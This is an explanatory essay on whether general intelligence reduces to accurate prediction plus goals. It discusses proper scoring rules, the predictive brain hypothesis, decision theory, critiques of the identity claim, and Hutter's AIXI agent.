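# Intelligence as Prediction: Does General Intelligence Reduce to Accurate Prediction Plus Goals?

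## What does it mean to say that intelligence is prediction?

The view that intelligence is prediction holds that a person, an animal or a machine is intelligent to the extent that it accurately predicts what will happen, including what would happen if it acted one way or another. The only other ingredient is a goal, which determines which of the predicted outcomes is worth bringing about. Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers have all arrived at some version of this view, and *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) is a recent defence of it. Part of its appeal is that it explains talents that seem different, such as those for chess, cookery and diplomacy, as one talent applied to different material.

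The idea took its modern form in two works published in 1943. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by modelling the world. He broke reasoning into three steps: translating an outside process into symbols, working from those symbols to others, and translating the result back, as an engineer does when building a bridge to a calculated design. Machines already did something similar. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations in a way that matched the height of the tide. Craik suspected that brains do the same, and that an animal with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arose. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) dealt with goals.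 It explained purposeful behaviour by feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the course of whatever is pursuing it. It also distinguished predictive pursuit from a simpler kind: an amoeba follows the source that attracts it, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and the paper suggested that humans might differ from other mammals in how many such layers of prediction they can manage. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where a plane would be when a shell arrived. It became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Craik had also cited anti-aircraft predictors, and Collins (2012), in *An asymmetric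 relationship*, reports that the cybernetician Warren McCulloch thought highly of his work.

### A predictor, a goal and a rule for choosing

Stated carefully, the claim has three parts: a predictor, a goal, and a decision rule. The predictor assigns probabilities to outcomes that nobody has observed yet. It need not use words or numbers. A driver who brakes when a ball rolls into the road is predicting that a child may follow, even if the driver never consciously thinks it. The goal ranks outcomes as better or worse. Where the ranking needs numbers, it becomes a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. The decision rule uses the probabilities and scores to choose an action. The standard rule is to multiply the score of each possible result of an action by its probability, add these up, and pick the action with the highest total.

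Suppose a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella rates the nuisance of carrying it at 1 and of getting wet at 10, and the umbrella would keep them completely dry. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home means an average nuisance of 0.3 × 10 = 3, compared with a certain 1 for carrying it, so they should carry it. The two options are equally bad when the chance of rain is 10%, since 0.1 × 10 = 1, so they should carry it only when the chance is higher than that.

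The goal, the decision rule and the forecast can each vary while the other two stay fixed. Someone with a different goal may barely mind the rain, so that getting wet is a loss of only 2. Given the same 30% forecast, this person rightly leaves the umbrella behind, since the average loss without it is 0.6, compared with 1 for carrying it. A second person has the original losses but a rule of always avoiding the worst possible outcome. This person carries the umbrella even at a 1% chance of rain, accepting a loss of 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.1. A third person has the original losses and the standard rule but believes the chance of rain is 5% when it is really 30%. This person leaves the umbrella at home only because the forecast is wrong, and the average loss is 3 instead of 1.

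The example also shows the value of accurate prediction. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a resident who knows only that figure carries the umbrella every day and loses 1 a day. A resident who knows each morning whether it will rain carries it only on wet days and loses 0.3 a day on average. Both have the same goal and follow the same rule, so the difference of 0.7 comes from prediction.

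Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a slightly different division in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the danger of superintelligent AI. They define intelligence as whatever does the work of both prediction and "steering", which means bringing about chosen outcomes. Steering includes planning and design as well as the goal and the rule for choosing. Anyone who thinks prediction accounts for more of intelligence than this has to show that planning and design are forms of prediction or follow from it.

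### How to grade a forecast

If intelligence is accurate prediction, we need a way to measure accuracy. This is difficult because a forecast of a 30% chance of rain isn't proved wrong by either rain or sunshine. A natural approach is to score each forecast by the probability it gave to what actually happened, then average the scores over many forecasts. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores 0.8 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't.

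That grade rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes, correctly, that the chance of rain is 80%. Saying 80% scores 0.8 on the eight days in ten when it rains and 0.2 on the other two, an average of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Saying 100% scores 1 on the eight rainy days and 0 on the other two, an average of 0.8. (The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement gives 0.64 for the honest forecaster in the same case, which omits the 0.04, but the conclusion is the same.) Anyone trained on this grade, human or machine, learns to express total certainty in whatever seems most likely.

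The log score fixes the problem by taking the logarithm of that probability. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half scores −1, a quarter scores −2, and an eighth −3, while full certainty in what then happens scores 0, the best possible. Here is how the forecaster who believes 80% can expect to do under both grades:

| Stated chance of rain | Average grade by probability | Average log score |
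|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |
| 99% | 0.79 | −1.34 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.79 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.72 |
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.76 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |

In the middle column, a forecaster scores best by claiming as much certainty as possible. In the right-hand column, the forecaster scores best by giving the honest figure of 80%, and moving away from it in either direction worsens the score. This result doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. For a true chance p and a stated chance q, the average log score is p × log q + (1 − p) × log(1 − q). Setting the slope with respect to q to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and the only solution is q = p.

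Statisticians call a score "strictly proper" when the honest forecast, and no other, does best on average. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) summarizes this as honesty being the best policy. The log score is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). Two other properties distinguish the log score. First, it depends only on the probability given to what happened, not on how the forecaster spread the rest over other outcomes. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 1979 proof by Bernardo that essentially no other proper score has this property when there are more than two possible outcomes. Second, the total is the same whether the forecaster predicts a combination of events in steps or all at once. A forecaster who gives rain 50%, and wind 25% if it rains, scores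 −1 and −2 on a wet and windy day. Giving "wet and windy" 12.5% scores −3, the same total.

This score has a drawback, which the top row of the table shows. As *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out, a single forecast made with total certainty that turns out wrong brings an infinite penalty, which no number of later successes can offset. Some critics therefore prefer a gentler score.

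The choice of scoring rule matters because strictly proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, as Du (2020) notes in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. This complicates the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement's claim that there is, roughly speaking, only one really good way to evaluate predictions. Suppose it rains on one day in a hundred, and one forecaster gives a 0.01% chance of rain every day while another gives 3%. Over the hundred days, their summed squared errors are about 1.00 and 1.03, so the first wins narrowly on the Brier score. Their log scores total about −13.3 and −9.4 bits, so the second wins easily, because the first was nearly certain it would stay dry on the day it rained. Du favours the log score, partly because it can be read directly as bits of information, and it is the better default. Still, only a perfect forecaster is sure to beat everyone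 else on every strictly proper score. All actual minds are imperfect forecasters, so which of them is more accurate depends somewhat on the scoring rule.

### What the claim is supposed to explain

The claim also needs a standard of intelligence that doesn't mention prediction. Otherwise one could define intelligence as accurate prediction, and the claim would be true and say nothing. The standard used here comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and noticed that most of them describe something an individual has in dealing with its surroundings, tie it to success at some objective, and stress adapting to new objectives and circumstances. They condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability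 to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that perceives and acts, and an environment is any situation or problem it might face. (They also turned the sentence into a formula.)

The definition specifies what intelligence achieves but not how. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explains that reasoning, planning and learning all help an agent reach its goals, but that intelligence is the effect of such capacities, and other beings might achieve the same effect through capacities that humans lack. The prediction claim is a proposal about how intelligence achieves this effect, namely that a single capacity, prediction, underlies all the others.

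Not everyone accepts the standard. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) reports that when two psychologists surveyed two dozen experts in 1986, they got two dozen definitions. Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so researchers infer it from performances and disagree about which performances count. Whether a young child who learns fast but can do little is more intelligent than an able adult who may learn slowly depends on whether one means learning or present ability. Mental arithmetic was once a mark of a good mind, but it looks trivial now that machines can do it. People also treat intelligence as a measure of a person's worth, which makes agreement harder. Gignac and Szodorai object that Legg and Hutter don't require the goals to be novel, which lets expertise pass for intelligence, and that they name no mechanism. The first objection is fair, though Legg and Hutter's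 phrase "a wide range of environments" addresses much of it. The prediction claim tries to supply the missing mechanism.

The definition requires a wide range, so it describes *general* intelligence. Many systems do intelligent work in a narrow range. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement gives two examples: the stock market, which forecasts company share prices better than nearly any individual, and the chess program Stockfish, which steers a chessboard better than any human. Neither works outside its domain. On the prediction view, accuracy in one domain is a kind of intelligence, and general intelligence is accuracy that carries over to domains the system has not encountered before. "General" here means broad, though psychologists also use "general intelligence" for the statistical finding that people who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on others.

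### Three claims of different strength

People who say that intelligence is prediction may mean any of three things, and evidence against one of them can leave another untouched.

The necessity claim is that nothing can reach varied goals reliably without predicting accurately. A counterexample would be a system that succeeds at many different goals in unfamiliar surroundings while nothing in it, explicit or implicit, tracks what leads to what. The amoeba is not a counterexample, because it has a single routine and fails as soon as that routine stops working. The claim becomes untestable if its defenders can always insist that a successful system must have been predicting somewhere inside. So there should be evidence of a hidden prediction besides the success it is meant to explain. Someone who examined the system's workings should be able to find what it predicts will follow from a given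 action.

The sufficiency claim is that accurate prediction, given a goal and a rule for choosing, is enough for intelligent action. A counterexample would be a system with a clear goal and a sensible rule that correctly predicts the result of any action it is asked about, but still acts stupidly, perhaps because it never asks about the one action that would have worked. Chen (2026) raises a related worry in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, which compares six definitions. Chen rates predictive ability highly but finds that it can't explain how predictions lead to benefits, and so adds the ability to gain from predictions. The goal and the rule for choosing already supply some of that ability, but the sufficiency claim is false if they don't supply all of it.

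The identity claim is the strongest: intelligence is accurate prediction, so more of one is always more of the other. By Legg and Hutter's standard, a counterexample to either of the weaker claims also refutes this one, but the identity claim can be false even if both weaker claims are true. This would happen if two systems had the same goal and one predicted more accurately, but the other did at least as well at everything either of them tried. A predictor with no goal is also an awkward case, because the identity claim implies that it is intelligent, perhaps even brilliant. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without an objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but add that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence.

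## What are the arguments for the claim?

Defenders of the claim draw on biology, neuroscience, the recent history of AI and decision theory. Their arguments are largely independent of one another and support different versions of the claim. They support the identity claim less strongly than its defenders tend to think.

### Acting in time

Tjøstheim and Stephens, two of the three authors of *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, first made the biological case in 2022. They accept Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence but want to know how living things actually achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their answer starts from speed:

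1. To stay alive, an organism must keep its temperature, energy and nutrients within limits, and for this it has to act on its surroundings.
2. Sensing, choosing what to do and moving all take time.
3. If the surroundings change faster than that, an action suited to what the organism has just sensed comes too late.
4. So the organism has to act on what is about to happen, and the more accurately it predicts this, the better its chances of surviving and reproducing.

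Suppose a lion takes a fifth of a second to react, and the antelope it is chasing runs at 20 metres a second. By the time the lion responds, the antelope has moved 4 metres. A lion that always ran towards the place where it last saw the antelope would tire before catching it.

A related argument is that some animals need better predictions than others because they face harder obstacles. An animal can jump a felled tree, climb over it or walk round it, so a rough prediction is enough. Fewer behaviours work on harder obstacles, so the animal has to distinguish more finely between its options. The hardest obstacles are other animals, because they make predictions too. Prey evolve escapes that are difficult to predict, predators evolve better prediction, and the same kind of race can develop between rivals and allies within a species. Tjøstheim and Stephens think this happened to humans.

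They measure accuracy with two terms from the science of measurement. "Trueness" means getting the category right, and "precision" means getting the details right. If a lion expects prey at the watering hole and prey comes, its prediction was true. Expecting an antelope in the morning is more precise than expecting some animal at some point in the day. The log score rewards both. Suppose one lion spreads its expectations evenly over twelve hours of daylight and another over only the three hours after dawn. If the antelope comes in one of those three hours, the vaguer lion scores −3.6 (log₂ 1/12) and the more precise lion scores −1.6 (log₂ 1/3). If it comes at noon, the vaguer lion still scores −3.6, but the other scores minus infinity because it gave noon no chance.

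On this account, general intelligence is the ability to carry predictions from one context to another. To do this, an animal has to ignore details of the setting in which it learned something, which makes its predictions less precise. A crow that knows exactly how one bin opens can predict that bin almost perfectly. The looser idea that lids lift when something pulls at the edge is less reliable for any given bin, but it applies to bins the crow has never seen. Tjøstheim and Stephens argue that evolution favours the looser kind of prediction when it beats guessing and saves enough wasted effort to make up for the extra brain tissue it requires. They add a second ingredient, trying things out in working memory, where the animal imagines turning or moving an object and compares the imagined result with the one it wants.

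As one example, Tjøstheim and Stephens cite a comparison of town and country finches by Audet and colleagues (2016). They report that the town birds were better at solving problems and at reversal learning, which means dropping a learned rule when the rewards change. Towns change quickly, so a bird there needs predictions that still work when its surroundings change. Country birds also predict their surroundings well, but those surroundings are steadier. The result fits the theory, but the tests measured how well the birds solved problems and did not measure how accurately they predicted anything. The claim that town birds have more general powers of prediction is therefore an interpretation of the result.

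Their other example is *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders and has a brain that would fit on the head of a pin. It enters its victim's web and plucks the threads, varying the rhythm until the resident calms down. In one experiment, spiders saw a lure from a raised perch, then climbed down to a place where they couldn't see it and had to choose between two paths. Each spider had one attempt and no practice, and almost all of them chose correctly. Yet there is little evidence that *Portia* learns much. Tjøstheim and Stephens conclude that it predicts difficult obstacles accurately within a narrow range, so its intelligence is high in degree but low in generality. The detour is good evidence of prediction, because the spider must keep track of where a path leads. The plucking is weaker evidence, since trying rhythms until one works only requires the spider to recognize success.

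The argument from speed supports the necessity claim well, at least for animals in fast-changing or crowded surroundings. (Bacteria at hot vents on the ocean floor, where food is abundant and little changes, can do without most prediction, but they don't pursue varied goals either.) It gives weaker support to the identity claim. Lions surround antelopes, and dolphins drive fish towards a waiting line of other dolphins, so that it matters less which way the prey turns. These hunters succeed more often without getting any better at predicting the individual animal. Tjøstheim and Stephens reply that better prediction may make such tactics possible, and surrounding an antelope does depend on foreseeing that it will have nowhere to run. But this reply supports only the view that prediction helps. They themselves say only that accurate prediction "approximates" intelligence, and they list several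 things that it leaves out.

### The predictive brain

If evolution favoured good predictors, the brain should show signs of it. The engineer Jeff Hawkins argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next. If someone moved the handle of your front door by an inch while you were out, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, even if you were thinking about something else. Hawkins took this to show that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and he considered this ability the basis of intelligence.

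The philosophers Jakob Hohwy, in *The Predictive Mind* (2013), and Andy Clark, in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), developed a broader theory called predictive processing. In this theory, the brain is a stack of levels. Each level predicts the activity of the one below, and the lowest predicts the signals from the senses. Only the errors travel upward, where they correct the predictions. Small, moment-to-moment corrections update the brain's estimate of the scene, while slower ones change the connections between neurons, which is learning. The brain also weighs errors by how reliable they are, so a surprising shape counts for less in fog than in daylight. It can reduce an error by changing its prediction or by acting to change the world, an idea that active inference takes further.

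Chen gives an everyday example. Someone who has just moved house expects a 30-minute walk to school and leaves 30 minutes before class. After 20 minutes they are only halfway. Because of this error, they revise their forecast to 40 minutes, which would make them 10 minutes late, so they run the second half at twice the speed and arrive on time.

As an argument about intelligence, the theory runs as follows:

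1. The brain's basic work is to predict its input and reduce the errors.
2. The intelligence of humans and other animals comes from the work of their brains.
3. So their intelligence is, at bottom, prediction.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't amount to the identity claim. Every brain would be reducing prediction errors, a goldfish's as well as a physicist's, so the theory wouldn't yet explain why the physicist is more intelligent. For that, differences in intelligence would have to correspond to differences in predictive accuracy. The first premise is also controversial, because it is much easier to show that the brain makes predictions than to show that it does nothing else.

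The best-known evidence that the brain makes predictions comes from dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague explained recordings from monkeys that received drops of juice. At first, the dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the cue came but the juice didn't, their firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due.

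This is what a method from reinforcement learning called temporal-difference learning would lead one to expect. The learner keeps a value function, an estimate of how much reward is still to come from the present situation. At each step it computes

error = reward received + value of the new situation − value of the old situation

and adjusts its estimates to make future errors smaller. Let the juice be worth 1. For an untrained monkey the juice is unexpected, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. For a trained monkey, the signal raises the estimate from 0 to 1 and so causes an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The juice then causes none, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The three results match the burst, the silence and the dip.

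This explanation fits the evidence very well and is still the standard one, but it has a rival. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong and colleagues argued from experiments on mice that dopamine helps animals look back from a reward to its likely cause. Even on the standard explanation, dopamine neurons predict only how much reward is coming. Something else in the animal has to determine that juice is a reward, so the dopamine finding fits the three-part view, which includes a separate goal, better than the view that prediction is everything.

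Research on language also supports the claim. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf et al., 2021) tested how well the internal activity of 43 language models could account for brain recordings from people reading or listening. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain better, but models that were better at other language tasks, such as judging grammar, did not. The obvious explanation is that models and brains resemble each other because both predict words.

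Antonello and Huth (2024) proposed a different explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* To predict words well, a model has to learn many facts about language, and those facts would be useful to a brain whatever it was doing. They found that models whose representations were more useful for many different language tasks also matched the brain better. Within a single model, the representations that were best for predicting the next word matched the brain less well than others did. That is hard to explain if models match the brain because both predict words.

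Reading times cause a similar problem. People read more slowly when a word is unexpected, and researchers measure this unexpectedness by "surprisal", which is the log score with the minus sign removed. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, Oh and Schuler (2023) found that larger models were worse at predicting where readers slow down, even though they were better at predicting text and so would be expected to do better. The larger models especially underestimated how long people would spend on names, probably because they had memorized many names that surprise an ordinary reader.

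Research published in 2025 partly reconciled these findings. AlKhamissi and colleagues, in *From Language to Cognition*, followed models through training and found that the link between how well they predicted words and how closely they matched the brain faded once they surpassed people at language. Kuribayashi and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, took predictions from the middle layers of large models instead of the last layer. These predictions fit human reading data at least as well as those of small models. So people seem to predict words as they read, but past a certain point a better predictor isn't a better model of a person. This weakens the neuroscientific argument, which relies on models resembling the brain, but it doesn't count against the necessity or sufficiency claim, since a machine could be intelligent without that resemblance.

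### From bacteria to language models

Some people make a much bolder claim, the identity claim. Agüera y Arcas (2025) argues in *What is Intelligence?* that intelligence and prediction are "actually equivalent", rather than intelligence being a side effect of solving prediction. He leads a research group at Google, where his team once worked on the phone keyboard that suggests the next word. He hadn't expected such a system to become intelligent just by growing because, as he told MIT's Poggio Lab in 2026, he assumed like almost everyone else that general intelligence would need some special structure. In 2021 he spent late nights talking to LaMDA, a very large next-word predictor, and found that it could write short working programs and explain why a joke was funny. In the book's preface, which Antikythera has put online, he traces the idea that prediction is the principle behind intelligence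 to the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz in the 1860s, and writes that it has only recently become plausible that prediction is all there is to intelligence.

The argument has a wide sweep, but its main steps are these:

1. Every living thing, down to a bacterium, survives by modelling its surroundings and responding in ways that keep it going, which is a form of prediction.
2. More complex life, including brains, arose when simpler predictors joined together.
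3. Language models that had learned to predict text turned out to be able to do a great many other things, without any special machinery for reasoning or common sense.
4. So prediction accounts for intelligence in all of them.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. He points out that there is nothing magical about the transformer, the design that most language models use, and that other designs work in much the same way if they are large enough. He also explains how prediction could lead to other abilities, such as multiplication. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, too many to memorize comfortably, so a system that must predict the answers compactly has to find a method of multiplying. In December 2025 he told Julien Crockett, in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, that the success of these models was "a very powerful vindication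 of the predictive brain hypothesis". This is too strong, given the mixed evidence from brain recordings and reading times. The models show that training a system to predict can produce wide-ranging abilities, which is an important discovery, but they don't show that brains got their abilities in the same way.

The steps about biology are looser. Agüera y Arcas treats temporal-difference learning as one of the methods that organisms evolved as their brains grew more complicated. "Prediction" has a definite meaning there, but a less definite one in his best-known experiment. His team filled a computer with thousands of 64-byte strings of random code, then repeatedly joined two at random, ran the result as a program and separated them again. After a few million repetitions, programs appeared that copied themselves, even when the team introduced no random mutations. This is a striking result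 about how something with a function could arise from something without one. But a program that copies itself needn't predict anything, so the experiment is evidence about the origin of life more than about the nature of intelligence.

Goodall (2026), an emeritus professor of writing in Sydney, identifies where the claim stops distinguishing intelligent things from others in her mostly favourable review, *Is AI really ‘intelligent’?* A rock cut in half is two rocks, but half a kidney no longer does a kidney's job. Agüera y Arcas treats this kind of function as the mark of intelligence, so Goodall asks whether a kidney or a leaf is intelligent. He told the Poggio Lab that it doesn't make much sense to deny intelligence to mushrooms and bacteria. One can say that intelligence comes in degrees and that a mushroom has very little, but a kidney has only one job and would score close to nothing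 by Legg and Hutter's standard, however well it did that job. If keeping any process going counts as prediction, then everything intelligent predicts, and the claim no longer tells us much.

When he spells out his view, it includes more than prediction. He told the Poggio Lab that the point of a brain is to predict different possible futures depending on one's own actions and to pick the better one. He described intelligence to Crockett as modelling the world, oneself and others so as to get on more successfully and persist through time. "Better" and "successfully" imply a goal, and "pick" implies a rule for choosing. This is the three-part view again, and it supports the sufficiency claim but not the book's stronger slogan.

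### Prediction and steering

The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement keeps the parts separate from the beginning. Its argument comes from decision theory:

1. Anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had probabilities for outcomes and a utility function that ranks them.
2. Reality provides a test of the probabilities, but no such test exists for the utility function.
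3. So the work of intelligence divides into prediction, which has a right answer, and steering, which can have any destination.

Two minds with the same information tend to agree more as they get better at predicting, because there is only one world to predict. Their goals can still differ, as when two equally skilled generals fight for opposite sides. Aesop's fox illustrates what happens when prediction and goals get mixed up. He jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and lets that failure affect his prediction of how they would taste, deciding that they were probably sour. If he later refuses to buy the same grapes cheaply from a rabbit who can jump higher, then either the jumping was a waste of energy or he is now missing a bargain.

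The supplement rests its first premise mainly on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which it states only roughly. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the proof in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. It concerns choices between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose that someone's preferences meet four conditions:

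- Completeness: given any two lotteries, they prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then they like A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

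Then we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The converse also holds. Choosing a zero and a unit fixes the numbers, as with temperature.

The umbrella example shows how utilities are assigned. The best outcome, staying dry with free hands, has a utility of 1, and the worst, getting wet, has a utility of 0. Carrying the umbrella has the same utility as the gamble between these two outcomes that is exactly as good. The person in the original example was indifferent between carrying the umbrella and leaving it at home when the chance of rain was 10%. Leaving it at home then gives a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, so carrying it has a utility of 0.9. When the chance of rain is 30%, leaving it at home has an average utility of 0.7, so the person should carry it.

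People who break the conditions can pay for it. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where they started, minus the money. This is the sort of waste that the supplement calls inefficiency. (Independence is the most disputed condition. Many people violate it in experiments, and some decision theorists think they are entitled to.)

However, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports only part of the supplement's conclusion that efficient agents are well described by beliefs as well as a utility function. The theorem takes the probabilities in its lotteries as given, so it doesn't derive an agent's beliefs. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices, but he had to assume more to do it.

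The two theorems also don't require the probabilities to be accurate. The person who left the umbrella at home because of a wrong forecast can satisfy every condition, and so avoid choices that work against each other, but still get wet too often. So the theorems don't establish the necessity claim, which is about accuracy. Support for that claim has to come from elsewhere, such as the argument about the lion.

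The theorems also don't establish what goes on inside the agent. They guarantee that a certain description will fit its choices, but that description could also fit a machine that looked up each choice in a long table. The same choices can even fit several descriptions. For example, a person who takes an umbrella may think the chance of rain is 30% and count getting wet as a loss of 10, or think the chance is 15% and count getting wet as a loss of 20. The average loss from leaving the umbrella behind is 3 either way.

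The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement accepts that real AI systems needn't have separate modules for predicting and steering, and it adds that the two are hard to separate because making good predictions involves steering. A physicist who wants to predict how matter behaves may have to build an apparatus, realize halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering. If this is right, someone can become a better predictor by becoming a better planner, and the necessity claim has a counterpart, that good prediction requires planning. An advocate of the identity claim would have to show that this kind of planning is itself prediction.

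### Two people who foresee rain

Chen objects to the identity claim with his own umbrella example. Two people predict rain, but only one takes an umbrella. If intelligence is predictive ability, they are equally intelligent, even though only one stays dry. The example of the person walking to school raises the same problem, since the revised prediction explains how they know they will be late but not why they start to run. The claim would also make weather and earthquake forecasting systems intelligent, and Chen thinks most people would refuse to call them that.

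As it stands, the two people in the umbrella example may differ only in their goals, because the one who gets soaked may not mind rain. Suppose instead that both want to stay dry, make the same weather forecast, and follow the standard rule for choosing, but one never thinks of the umbrella. The difference in results then looks like a difference in intelligence.

An advocate of the identity claim can accept that the weather model is intelligent in a very narrow way. That isn't absurd. If engineers connect the model to a flood barrier, with an instruction to close it whenever the expected damage exceeds the cost of closing, the combination does something rather intelligent, and most of the skill lies in the forecast. But without the barrier and the instruction, the model achieves nothing, and Legg and Hutter judge intelligence by achievement.

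Chen amends the prediction account by defining intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He calls the ability to benefit "gainability" and divides it into the ability to think of possible actions and the ability to judge how good a situation is. He reports that Tjøstheim and Stephens leave such benefits out of their account, largely because observers disagree about what is beneficial. When an animal licks a wound, for example, one observer sees healing and another sees a risk of infection. Chen answers that the everyday idea of intelligence already depends on what individuals believe and want.

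This gives up the identity claim. If two people can predict equally well but differ in intelligence because one gains more from the predictions, then intelligence isn't the same thing as accurate prediction, and Chen says outright that prediction alone isn't sufficient. The sufficiency claim is less vulnerable, because judging how good a situation is belongs to the goal, or to a prediction of how well things will go from there. But the three-part view doesn't obviously cover coming up with possible actions.

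Chen argues that the ability to think of many possible actions is separate from prediction, because someone can foresee the results of any action but think of very few, or think of many but predict poorly. He would call both people highly intelligent. In his example, a student who finds ten solutions to a mathematical problem is more likely to hit on an elegant one than a student who finds only one or two. But a student who can't tell which of ten attempts will work is only guessing. Even a very inventive person therefore needs some accuracy, so Chen's argument doesn't refute the claim that intelligence requires prediction.

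His other argument compares playing a game of chess with watching one on television. He says that predicting the outcome takes the same ability in both cases, so coming up with one's own moves must take a different ability. This is less convincing, because predicting a televised game between grandmasters requires foreseeing the moves they will find. A viewer who could do that reliably would also know what a grandmaster would play in the viewer's own game and could play it, though this works only for moves that some grandmaster would have thought of.

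## Would a perfect predictor with a goal know what to do?

We can test the sufficiency claim fairly by giving an agent a goal, a rule for choosing and every advantage in prediction, then seeing whether anything is still missing. Marcus Hutter, Legg's co-author on the definition of intelligence, proposed a design for such an agent in 2000 and called it AIXI. It combines a universal method of prediction with the standard rule for choosing.

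### An ideal agent on paper

The method of prediction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. It discards the programs whose output doesn't match the data so far, and gives each of the others a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote among the remaining programs.

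Legg and Hutter explain the preference for short programs with the IQ-test question "What follows 2, 4, 6, 8?" Most people say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. If a program for the even numbers takes 20 bits and a program for the longer formula takes 50, the even numbers get 2³⁰, or about a billion, times the weight.

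*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) derives a strong guarantee for Solomonoff's predictor. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the data. That program alone gives the true sequence a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, however long the sequence gets, so the predictor's total log score never falls below −1,000. A predictor that gave every bit an even chance would score −1,000,000 on a million-bit sequence. Each time Solomonoff's predictor gives the correct next bit less than an even chance, it loses more than one point, so this happens fewer than 1,000 times in total. If the data are partly random, its probabilities converge on the true ones, provided that some program can compute them.

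AIXI adds actions and rewards. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives a perception x, which includes a reward r. If it has m steps to live, it chooses its first action like this:

first action = argmax a₁ Σx₁ max a₂ Σx₂ … max aₘ Σxₘ (r₁ + … + rₘ) × Σq 2^−ℓ(q)

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- Σq 2^−ℓ(q) is the predictor. Here q stands for any program that would output exactly the perceptions x₁ to xₘ if someone fed it the actions a₁ to aₘ, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Adding up the weights of these programs shows how plausible those perceptions are, given those actions.
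- (r₁ + … + rₘ) is the goal, the total reward the agent would collect.
- Each Σx averages over the things the agent might perceive at that step, and each max assumes that it will then take the best action available.
- The argmax at the front picks the first action of the best plan.

At each later step, the agent keeps only the programs that fit its history and repeats the calculation. So AIXI has exactly the three parts of the prediction view, and its predictor is the best anyone has described.

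*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter and Legg co-wrote, says AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent gets a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, if simpler environments count for more. AIXI therefore gets the top score on Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence. This is less surprising than it sounds, because they derived the formula from AIXI's equations.

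The agent that does best on average may not do best in every world. Hutter gives the example of two worlds in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 1 leads to a reward at every later step and action 0 leads to none. In the other, the effects are reversed. No agent can know which world it is in before choosing, so every agent does disastrously in one of them.

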